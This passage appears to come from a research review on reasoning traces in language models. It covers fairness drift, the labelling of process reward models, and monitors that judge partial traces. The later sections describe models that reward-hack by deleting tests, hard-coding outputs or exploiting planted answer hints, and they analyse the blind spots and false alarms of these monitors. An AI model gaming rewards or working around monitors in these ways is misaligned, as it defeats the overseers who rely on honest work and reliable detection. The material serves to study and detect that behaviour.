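Longer traces also tend to show other kinds of bias. In *BiasTrace* (2026), Qwen3 traces labeled as overthinking, either by annotators or automatically, averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. Even after accounting for length, the odds of a biased output were about 2.5 times as high in these traces as in the others. Difficult or ambiguous cases could cause both the overthinking and the bias.

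### Decisions about people

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models treat similar people differently. They gave three 32-billion-parameter models pairs of profiles that differed only in sex or race. Each model predicted, once with reasoning and once without, whether each person earned over $50,000 a year, would reoffend or would default on a credit card payment. The table counts pairs by whether the model gave both people the same answer.

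| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Different answers without reasoning** | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning created 5.7 times as many differences as it removed because almost all the pairs agreed to begin with. It separated only 9% of the pairs that had agreed and brought 90% of those that had differed into agreement. Pan and colleagues calculate that reasoning would have created two to seven times as many differences as it did if the models had changed their answers to the two profiles independently.

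The team then forced an answer after each tenth of the trace. In the pairs that reasoning separated, the average gap between the two probabilities of "yes" was 0.02 without reasoning and 0.84 at the end. Usually one person's prediction stayed about the same while the other's gradually moved to the opposite answer. The researchers picked these pairs for their different final answers, so the gap had to be large by the end, but the curve also shows it widening as the trace goes on.

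Much of this drift may not be prejudice against a particular group, since the 3,508 new differences split fairly evenly. In 1,638 of them, only the man or the white person got a "yes", and in 1,870, only the woman or the non-white person did. Any small change to a prompt can redirect a long trace, so pairs that differ only in an irrelevant word would be a useful control. The split was less even in some cases. After reasoning, QwQ-32B predicted that only the non-white defendant would reoffend in 269 of these pairs, and that only the white defendant would in 82.

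### Larger reasoning budgets

If biases generally grow over a trace, models should become more biased when given more room to reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 management scenarios covering six biases known from human psychology, using reasoning limits from zero to 8,192 tokens.

Bias neither reliably fell nor clearly rose overall as the models used more tokens. Only anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned in the prompt, appeared in the direction usual for humans. Asking models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios this could be chance (p = 0.057).

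The amount of reasoning varied much less than the token limits did. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens increased Claude Haiku 4.5's average use from 437 to 620. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every non-zero limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used roughly 1,300 to 1,600. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens the models actually used. The results provide little evidence about whether a bias would grow over a trace of 10,000 tokens.

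### How early settling and late drift fit together

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of traces. Scalena and colleagues selected traces in which reasoning made the right answer much more likely, which favours traces with a clean jump followed by a stable answer. The Donation Bet trajectories include only traces in which the model changed its estimate at least once. The widening gap in the fairness experiment comes from pairs that ended in disagreement. None of these samples can show how common early settling or late drift is among all traces.

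The task also matters. In an AIME problem, the answer is fixed once the model has done the decisive calculation, and a correct recheck gives the same number. When the model estimates giraffe spots, it can lower one assumption by a quarter and still be reasonable, so it can reopen the answer for as long as it keeps writing. If this is the main difference, the Donation Bet should have much less effect on problems with an exact, checkable answer. Claude-Sonnet-5 refused to adopt users' wrong answers on puzzles and equations, which fits that prediction, although the pressure there came from the user and not from the model's own values.

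Models also differ on the same task. Gemma's boundary came much earlier than gpt-oss-20b's, and the bet made Claude Opus 4.7's median estimates diverge during the trace but not Qwen3.6's. A model with a flat trajectory can still be biased if it favours one side from its first estimate. A hint that becomes readable again near the end of a trace, as in Mirtaheri and Belkin's example, doesn't prove late drift.

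Researchers could separate these cases by forcing the model to answer after every sentence in all traces, including those that end in a wrong or favoured answer. For estimates, they would need to track the whole range of likely answers, because a model's estimate can fall from 54 million to 41 million without crossing the threshold.

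## What error positions imply for step-level training

A process reward model learns to score reasoning steps from labeled examples. If the labels mark the wrong steps, or if errors tend to occur at certain positions, the model can learn those patterns too.

### How developers have labelled steps

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to competition problems. People labeled the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. After filtering, the dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and most of the labels are on solutions that fail.

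Later that year, the team behind *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts. If c out of N rollouts from a step reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

The team trained on hard labels called "has potential" and "no potential". The names are accurate because the label records whether the model can still succeed from that step, not whether the step is true.

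Sampling rollouts from every step is expensive. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, which searches only for the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and narrows the search by bisection:

1. Cut the solution in the middle and sample several rollouts from there.
2. If any rollout reaches the right answer, treat the first half as sound and search the second half.
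3. If none does, search the first half.
4. Repeat until one step is left, and label it as the first error.

In the paper's illustration, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 gets the label. A 64-step solution needs 6 cuts instead of 64. With 8 rollouts per cut, that means 48 rollouts instead of 512.

Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million labels this way. When they used a model trained on them to weight a vote among sampled answers, Gemini Pro's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 51% to 69.4%. Part of that gain probably came from the voting itself.

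### When a model can recover from its error

Bisection assumes that a rollout can't succeed once the solution contains an error, but reasoning models often break this assumption. Suppose an eight-step solution has its first error at step 3, the model sometimes repairs it, and each cut uses 8 rollouts.

| Cut after step | Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that at least one of 8 succeeds | Where the search goes next if one does |
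|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 94% | Steps 5–8 |
| 6 | 20% | 83% | Steps 7–8 |
| 7 | 5% | 34% | Step 8 |

The search ends at step 7 or 8 in 78% of runs. It can end at step 3 only if there are eight failures in a row after step 4 and eight more after step 3. If the success rate is 30% at both points, that happens about once in 300 runs.

The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If the model succeeds only 10% of the time from a sound step, there is a 43% chance that all 8 rollouts fail and the search looks for an error before that step. Sampling more rollouts makes this mistake less likely but the first one more likely, because the model gets more chances to recover from an error.

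In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared labelling methods by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the exact first error in faulty solutions and its accuracy at passing correct ones. In the best-of-eight test, the trained model picks one of eight sampled solutions.

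| Source of labels | Examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the least training data. All four models scored about the same on the best-of-eight test, and a simple majority vote beat them all at 66.2%.

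On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the rollout-trained model that used Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of sound solutions but located only 4% of first errors. The other rollout-trained model located 12% of first errors but rejected nearly half of the sound solutions.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was, which removed about 60% of the data. An error-finder trained on the remaining 40% was about as good as one trained on the full set of judge labels.

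Another remedy, used in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), is to have the judge read the rest of the trace and mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it. In the first fence trace, this rule would mark the miscount at step 3 as incorrect even though the final answer is right.

### How labelling rules tie errors to positions

If labelling stops at the first error, an early error leaves few labelled steps. The labelling rule also affects whether a scorer can learn to use position as a shortcut. The table below shows the share of labels at each step that are "wrong" under three rules. It assumes ten-step solutions in which each step has a 10% chance of being the first error if all earlier steps are correct.

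| Step | Stop at the first error | Stop at the first error, failed solutions only | Mark every step from the first error on as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 21% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 65% |

For every 1,000 solutions, stopping at the first error leaves 1,000 labels at step 1 and only 387 at step 10, but the share of labels that mark a step as wrong stays the same. A step's position therefore doesn't help the scorer predict whether the step is wrong. Under the other two rules, a scorer can do better by giving late steps lower scores, whatever they contain. PRM800K mostly contains failed solutions, although its mix of solution lengths would blur the pattern.

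If early steps are riskier, stopping at the first error creates the opposite shortcut. Suppose the hazard is 20% at each of the first three steps and 2% at each later step. Of 1,000 solutions, 200 have their first error at step 1 and only about 10 at step 4. A scorer could approve almost every late step and rarely be wrong.

Wrong steps are also scarce overall. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of PRM800K's steps are labelled correct, but only 14.2% of its solutions are. Each solution has about 11 labels and usually at most one wrong step, so many of the other 26.9% of steps are probably labelled neutral.

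They argue that this imbalance makes scorers too generous. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer accepted 95% of the sound steps but rejected only 31% of the faulty ones. If a scorer passes a share α of wrong solutions and every right one, and a share p of all solutions are right, the accuracy of picking from a very large sample approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p at 30% and α at 20%, accuracy can't exceed 68%, however many solutions the model samples. Rejecting some right solutions only means the model needs more samples.

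The remedy trains the scorer to rank a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same prefix. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. The rest of the 220,000 training pairs use a later step from the same solution as the incorrect choice. Such a step may be true but come too early, as when a solution states the root of an equation before simplifying the equation. Training on these pairs lowered the share of faulty steps that the scorer accepted from 69% to 47%, but most of the pairs train it to judge whether steps are in order rather than whether they are true.

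### Do scorers learn position?

The most direct test comes from *PRMBench* (2025), which has 6,216 solutions, many with planted errors at different steps. Closed general-purpose models found errors about equally well at every position. Several process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, did better when the error came later. They may have learned to score late steps lower, or the extra context before later steps may make errors easier to detect. Adding harmless restatements before the same error would help separate these explanations.

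Zhang and colleagues found that four open process reward models gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that these models had shifted from judging the process to judging the answer.

A scorer could produce much of this final-step pattern without using position. In a failed solution, the chance of success is zero by the last step, so a scorer trained to predict success should often give that step its lowest score. Majority voting got about a third of the problems wrong, so at least that share of individual solutions probably failed. The pattern is therefore good evidence that these scorers don't mark the first error, but weak evidence that they learned to score by position.

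*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that a scorer's estimates of eventual success became less reliable at later steps of a solution. Using the scorer to guide a search step by step did no better than picking the best of several finished solutions.

### Labels for traces that recover

Some researchers treat everything after an error as wrong by definition. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) takes as an axiom that a solution with an incorrect step has a wrong answer. The first fence trace ends with the right cost, so under that axiom it contains no incorrect step.

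*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested existing scorers on solutions with right answers, some free of errors and some in which the model made a mistake and fixed it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rated 98% of the error-free solutions correct, but only 88% of the self-corrected ones. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd's model. Some of those rejections may be fair, since the self-corrected solutions do contain errors.

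They then wrote two rules for the steps after an error:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on the mistake is incorrect.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct.

A reasoning model applied these rules to long traces on competition problems and produced 1.7 million training examples. In a manual check of possible judges, OpenAI's o1 judged about 96% of steps correctly, and GPT-4o about 67%.

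The resulting 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 81.6% accuracy on MATH500 when picking the best of 64 solutions, compared with 77.8% for the next best scorer. Its advantage over the average of five other scorers was larger on tests with longer traces.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trace length (tokens) | 2,339 | 5,376 | 8,150 | 12,908 |
| Advantage (percentage points) | 0.4 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |

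Longer traces also come from harder problems, and most scorers were already at about 95% on GSM8K. The new scorer's advantage on AIME is two or three problems out of 30, and Math-Shepherd's scorer tied with it there.

Yang and colleagues also retrained their scorer on the same solutions cut off at the first error. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 78.0%, then returned to 79.2% when they added more solutions to make up for the lost labels. On AIME, the scorer trained on the full labels still did better, with seven problems correct versus five. Much of the benefit of labeling past the first error on MATH500 therefore seems to come from having more labels per solution. But this test ranks solutions by the score of their last step, so it can't show how well a scorer judges a correction in the middle of a solution.

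The new scorer had an F1 of 0.83 on individual steps, against 0.77 for the next-best scorer. The test labels came from o1 and human annotators, so they probably favour a scorer trained on similar judgements.

### How well models find the first error

A model that is good at finding errors in short solutions can still be poor at finding them in long traces. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' reported scores on ProcessBench with He and colleagues' reported scores on DeltaBench, where the task is to find every faulty section of a long trace. The two F1 scores measure performance on different tasks, so the rankings are more informative than the gaps between scores.

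| Model | ProcessBench F1 | DeltaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 19.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the best score on DeltaBench, 40.8. General models did worse as traces grew from a few thousand tokens to 4,000–7,000, while process reward models performed about the same. He et al. suggest this difference arises because process reward models judge one section at a time.

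The evaluation may understate what process reward models can do because it flagged only sections that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. Ranking sections by score avoids that cut-off, and the section that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored lowest was faulty 49% of the time.

These models are old, but recent results are also much better on short solutions. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a language-model judge found the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, and was within one step in 94. Specialised scorers have improved less, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result among those compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

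Errors in long agent runs remain difficult to locate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best exact-match rate was 63.2% on short science runs and 26.8% on long software runs. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1.5 steps on the science runs and 6.9 on the software runs.

Accuracy on individual steps can hide this weakness. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy on individual steps was 4 to 13 points lower on the longest quarter of runs, while accuracy in finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. False alarms accumulate over a longer run, which may account for part of the difference.

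If a developer wants to cut a trace at the suspected error and restart it from there, it matters whether the chosen step comes before or after the first error. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), when smaller models look for their own mistakes, they more often choose a step after the first error, so the restarted trace still contains it.

A test of locating errors can also be too easy if most first errors occur at the same step. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1% of first errors in 116 faulty research-agent runs came at the first tool call, so always guessing that step would score 68.1%. The paper attributes this concentration partly to the testing software. ProcessBench's F1 score prevents this shortcut because a model that always reports an error misjudges every correct solution and scores zero.

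A verifier can also score low because its rule for what counts as an error differs from the benchmark's. Across three successive checkpoints of the *LeanPRM* verifier, the number of times it flagged a step earlier than the one ProcessBench marks rose from 158 to 379. The team thinks its stricter rule on missing justifications explains most of the verifier's lower score, but has not tested this.

### Assigning credit in reinforcement learning

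Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't show which step caused a success or failure. Step-level training can reward each step for its correctness or for how much it changes the chance of success.

The table below shows an example six-step trace on a problem that the model solves 60% of the time. The success rates come from rollouts after each step, and the last three columns show the labels under different rules.

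| Step | Success rate afterwards | Change | Hard rollout label | Every step from the first error is wrong | Error propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the problem | 0.60 | 0 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2. Picks a good method | 0.80 | +0.20 | Right | Right | Right |
| 3. Misreads a number | 0.30 | −0.50 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. Does correct arithmetic with it | 0.30 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
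| 5. Reworks the problem and gets the correct number | 0.70 | +0.40 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 6. Keeps the old number and answers | 0 | −0.70 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Hard rollout labels mark only the last step as wrong, because the model could still succeed after each of the others. Marking every step from the first error onward as wrong penalizes step 5, even though that step more than doubled the chance of success. Training on many traces labeled this way could teach the model not to check its work.

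*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) proposes rewards that fall at the first error and stay low for the rest of the solution. That makes sense for models that rarely recover, but it would discourage the corrections that reasoning models depend on.

Scoring each step by its change in success rate penalizes step 3 and rewards step 5. The changes add up to −0.60, the final result minus the starting success rate. If the model had accepted the new number at step 6, that step's change would have been +0.30 and the total +0.40, but step 3 would still have received −0.50.

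This method doesn't always penalize the first error most. Here the largest drop comes at step 6, where the model ignores its own correct result, while an annotator would mark step 3.

Credit based on changes in the success rate also doesn't reward the model for padding its trace, because harmless extra steps leave that rate unchanged. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the scores for all steps. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, the model can raise that sum by writing more of them.

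*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment that fits this concern. A half-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with process rewards alone had a trace-validity score of 0.22, and its traces were often long and contradictory. Giving the final answer a 10% weight raised the score to 0.60.

The main difficulty with success rates is noise. With 8 rollouts per step and a success rate near 0.5, the standard error of a change is about 0.25, so the +0.20 at step 2 could easily be chance. Coarser labels reduce the problem. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) turns relative changes in success into positive or negative labels. When the researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand, they changed 46.

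### Deviations made of valid steps

A scorer trained on correctness labels could approve every step of the second fence trace, where the model accepts the user's £216. Reinforcement learning would then make such traces more common.

Multiplying step scores can also reward a model for stopping early. Suppose a scorer doesn't catch the miscount in the first fence trace and gives every step 0.97. The trace scores 0.83 if the model stops at step 6 with £216, and 0.74 if the model goes on to find and correct the mistake. A model that stops when it reaches its preferred answer would therefore score higher than one that keeps checking.

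Changes in success rate can catch some of these cases. When the second trace starts working backwards from £216, the chance of reaching £224 falls, even though the calculation is correct. But this works only if the trainer knows the right answer and the model sometimes reaches it despite the suggestion. If the model follows the suggestion 95% of the time, its success rate starts at 5%, so no step can lower it by more than 5 points. The trainer can then see the damage only by comparing this rate with the model's success rate on the same question without the suggestion.

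Consistency training uses that comparison. The developer collects the model's response to a plain question, adds a suggestion or other cue to the prompt, and trains the model to give the original response. Nobody has to decide which step is biased, but the method preserves any honest errors in the original response. It also needs cues that are irrelevant, since a model should change its answer when a user points out a mistake.

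Estimates such as the number of spots on all giraffes may have no right answer to train on. A trainer could instead prompt the model both when a high number would benefit a good cause and when a low number would, then penalise the gap between its average estimates in the two cases. That penalty applies to a group of traces, so it can reduce the bias without identifying the step that introduced it.

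## What a monitor can tell from part of a trace

A monitor meant to stop a model has to judge from the part of the trace written so far, while a trainer can wait until the trace is finished before labelling its steps. The monitor predicts what the model will do, so a developer can use it to halt the model. Researchers also cut finished traces at different points and force the model to answer, to see how early the outcome was fixed. This shows what the model could already have answered at each point, which helps only in judging the trace afterwards.

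### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning ends

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict whether a model would refuse a harmful request. They gave requests from three benchmarks (StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench) to five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made these models by fine-tuning safety-trained ones to reason, which weakened their tendency to refuse. The traces often contain signs of both refusal and compliance. One includes statements that a request is illegal and that the model shouldn't answer, but the model still gives the instructions.

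The predictor was a linear probe on the activations at the end of each sentence. For the model s1.1-7B on StrongReject, the probe identified safe responses with an F1 of 69.1, while GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text of the trace, scored 52.1. The gap was similar on SORRY-Bench (71.1 against 50.9) and HarmBench (73.7 against 55.0). About 27% of the StrongReject responses were safe, so a monitor that called every response safe would score about 43, not far below GPT-4.1-nano.

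Part of the probe's advantage may come from its labelled training examples, since GPT-4.1-nano had none. But the probe also beat the larger GPT-4.1 in a small test where each had 100 labelled examples. The advantage is less clear for the two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The probe still had the best F1 on StrongReject, but a text classifier that scored the trace one paragraph at a time did as well or better on a measure that covers all thresholds.

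### How early is early?

Chan and colleagues also gave the probe only the opening of longer traces from s1.1-7B. After 20 sentences, it had some success predicting a response up to 50 sentences later. With 30 to 40 sentences, its F1 at that distance was about 50 to 60, and with five or fewer, it was 35 to 40.

These traces averaged 239 sentences, so a prediction made at sentence 20 about the response at sentence 70 stays within the first third of a typical trace. The researchers made their labels by cutting each trace after every sentence and forcing the model to respond immediately. The label for an early prefix therefore records what the model would do if it stopped there, which may differ from what it would do after more reasoning. As with other forced endings, the model may also continue reasoning inside the response.

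The labels in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) are closer to what a live monitor needs because they come from rollouts in which the model keeps reasoning before it responds. The paper runs ten rollouts from each sentence.

In a further test, Chan and colleagues predicted the response to the full trace from different shares of it. F1 rose in a roughly straight line, from about 50 with none of the trace to 75–80 with all of it, which puts it at only about 63 to 65 halfway through. They conclude that reliable prediction takes about half the trace, but a steady rise does not show a point where predictions become reliable. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, the curve levelled off instead. A monitor can also identify the halfway point only if the trace's length is known in advance, as it was here because the researchers set the token budget.

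Probes trained to judge the response immediately after a prefix predicted distant responses better than probes trained for that distance. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model largely settles its stance early. The difference could also come from the amount of training data, since the first kind of probe could learn from every prefix of a trace, while a probe for one distance may have had only one example per trace.

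*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that for some poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe's refusal score stayed high throughout the reasoning and then dropped over the last few tokens before the response. A monitor that stopped reading before those tokens would predict a refusal.

### Training a model to be easier to predict

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to write traces that reveal more about its responses. They sampled several traces and responses for each request and rewarded a trace if it made its own response more likely than the other traces did. The training used no safety labels and no feedback from a monitor.

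They then cut new traces at every sentence, sampled a continuation from each prefix, and tested how well monitors could predict whether the continuation was safe. The table gives balanced accuracy over all prefixes for a text monitor (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and a linear probe.

| Benchmark | Text monitor, before training | Text monitor, after | Probe, before training | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
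| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongReject | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

Anwar and colleagues also measured accuracy after one, two and five sentences, halfway through, and at the end. Training helped at almost every position, so the gain doesn't come only from prefixes that are nearly complete. However, the team capped traces at 500 tokens, and the original model's traces averaged 482 to 487, so many of them probably hit the cap and ended before the reasoning was finished.

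One request asked the model to persuade people to make a cleaning product from bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic fumes. Before training, the text monitor was right about only 9 of 33 prefixes. Only 5 of the continuations were unsafe, so at least 19 of its 24 mistakes were false alarms. After training, it was right about 31 of 35 prefixes, and 5 continuations were again unsafe.

More generally, the trained models wrote fewer prefixes stating plans to comply that the response didn't carry out. Abandoned plans are a particular problem for prefix monitors, which don't read the later part of the trace where the model drops the plan.

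### Watching code as the model writes it

A coding agent can pass its tests by fixing the program or by taking a shortcut, such as deleting a failing test or hard-coding the expected output. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for these shortcuts that scores the activations Qwen3-8B already computes as it writes. They used prompts that permitted shortcuts because the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs under a neutral prompt.

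Once the model had finished its last turn, the monitor distinguished shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem with an AUC of 0.987. Three quarters of the way through the turn, the AUC was 0.949. After one quarter, it was 0.716 on tasks where the agent couldn't edit the tests.

Jiang and colleagues calculated these positions from the length of the finished turn, which isn't available to a live monitor. Their results also don't show whether the monitor detects a shortcut before the agent writes it, and the agent may have already written the hard-coded outputs to the file by the three-quarter mark.

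### Cutting finished traces to find shortcuts

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cut finished traces to catch models that earn a reward through a loophole while writing a plausible solution. They assume that using a loophole takes less work than solving the problem. If a forced answer already earns the reward near the start of the trace, the model probably didn't need the rest. They measure this with the TRACE score:

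1. Cut the trace at several percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning, open an answer tag and sample answers.
3. Average the reward that those answers earn.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace kept, and take the area under the curve.

Here are two invented traces that both earn the full reward in the end.

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
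|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Uses a loophole | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |

The threshold is the model's own average score before reinforcement learning. A response that scores higher counts as cheating.

Wang and colleagues built loopholes into maths and coding tasks and trained small models until the models exploited the loopholes. One maths loophole put the right answer in front of the question, where it looked like a problem number. For example, a question about how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form began with "24." To confirm that a response was cheating, the team put a wrong number there instead and checked whether the model failed.

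For Qwen2.5-3B trained with this loophole, the TRACE score detected cheating with an F1 close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full trace. In a coding task where the prompt contained the solution, TRACE's F1 was about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter text monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE's F1 was still above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training problems contained hints. All these loopholes were artificial, and Wang and colleagues expect real ones to be subtler.

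Another loophole rewarded any negative answer. Some models learned to solve the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer, so a monitor reading the text would have found nothing wrong until the last few characters. But the models were already disposed to cheat well before that point, since they gave negative answers even when the trace was cut off early and they were forced to answer.

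### Honest solving that looks like cheating

The TRACE score rises whenever an answer is available early, whether or not the model cheated. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 after a fraction b of the trace, the score is 1 − b. Scalena and colleagues found commitment boundaries, mostly in traces that ended in right answers, that would give scores of about 0.77–0.87 for Gemma and 0.32–0.57 for gpt-oss-20b. A threshold suited to gpt-oss-20b would therefore flag many honest traces from Gemma.

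Comparing a model with its earlier version avoids that problem, but training can teach a model to keep checking answers it already has, which raises the score. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on problems without loopholes and adjusting the threshold.

Another difficulty is that questions a model can guess raise the score. With four options, random guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 at every early cut, so an honest trace that reaches its answer 60% of the way through would score 0.55 instead of 0.40. If the model can answer without any reasoning, the score is close to 1.

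The threshold can also be too high. If the model already exploited hints before training, its starting score includes that cheating, and the method will miss some later cases. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to cheat in ways that only work with the full trace, though they didn't test this.

A high score is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate, for example by repeating the wrong-number test.

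### The limit on early detection

A prefix monitor can detect a deviation only if it has begun, or if something in the prefix predicts it. Let B be the share of deviations that have begun by the cut, d the share of those that the monitor flags, and q the share it flags among deviations that haven't begun. Then:

recall = B × d + (1 − B) × q

If nothing in the prefix predicts later deviations, q is no higher than the monitor's false-alarm rate. For a monitor with few false alarms, recall is then roughly B × d.

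Suppose that 60% of deviations begin in the first fifth of the trace, 25% in the middle three fifths and 15% in the last fifth. A monitor reads the first 30% and catches 80% of the deviations that have begun. If those in the middle are evenly spread, a sixth of them have begun by the cut:

B = 60% + 25% × (1/6) ≈ 64%

recall ≈ 64% × 80% ≈ 51%

Even a perfect detector would find only 64% of deviations at this point. If the monitor could also predict 40% of those still to come, its recall would rise from 51% to about 66%. It is plausible that a monitor could predict whether a model will follow a hint, since probes applied before the reasoning begins can partly do so. Predicting biases that grow late in a trace may be much harder.

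B varies widely between models and tasks. If deviations began as early as Zhu and colleagues' failure onsets, a monitor that read the first 30% of the trace could reach a recall of about 85%. The first errors of Dixit and colleagues' fully trained Falcon model came later, on average 64% of the way through the trace, so at most 51% of them were in the first 30%.

### Reading the start, the end or everything

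A monitor can at best predict a deviation from text written before it, but text written afterwards may contain the deviation's results. This is one advantage of reading the end of a trace rather than the start.

This comparison of the options uses a hypothetical set of 10,000 traces of 40 steps each, 100 of which contain a deviation. Deviations begin at the same positions as before. The monitor catches 80% of deviations whose starting point it reads, and half of those that began in an earlier part it skipped. It checks one step at a time and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound steps.

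| Part of the trace read | Steps read | Deviations found, out of 100 | Sound traces flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 12 | 51 | 578 |
| Last 30% | 12 | 56 | 578 |
| First and last 30% | 24 | 75 | 1,122 |
| Everything | 40 | 80 | 1,799 |

A monitor that reads the middle as well as both ends finds 5 more deviations but raises 677 more false alarms. Reading only the end works slightly better than reading only the start, because half of the earlier deviations remain detectable at the end. If fewer than about 45% were detectable there, reading the start would work better. A monitor that reads only the end also can't begin until the model has written at least 70% of the trace, and an agent may have acted by then.

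Reading only the final answer is even worse. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that it misses 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledges a misleading hint's influence. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint had an influence, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it, so even a monitor that read both would find no admission.

### False alarms and the cost of stopping

Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check physics solutions, either step by step or by reading the whole solution. When the monitors saw one new step at a time, without the later ones, their balanced accuracy averaged 61.4%, compared with 63.7% for the whole solution. They missed 42% of the faulty solutions instead of 38%. The choice of monitor made a much larger difference. Judging step by step, Fable 5 flagged about 3% of sound solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82%.

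False alarms can also make a monitor look effective. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that did things like leak data or install hidden backdoors. A monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but over three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong.

The timing measure is the share of detected runs in which the first alert comes at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. For the rule-based monitor this was 23%, about the same as for alerts at random times (24%). With 86% recall, the monitor caught only about 20% of all harmful runs in that window. An alert before the harmful step could still be a genuine prediction, but only if the rule fires less often on honest runs of the same task.

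When misconduct is rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Jiang and colleagues combined their activation scores with features of the finished files, and the resulting monitor caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest runs. If those rates held for an agent that took shortcuts in 0.9% of runs, 10,000 runs would produce about 89 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

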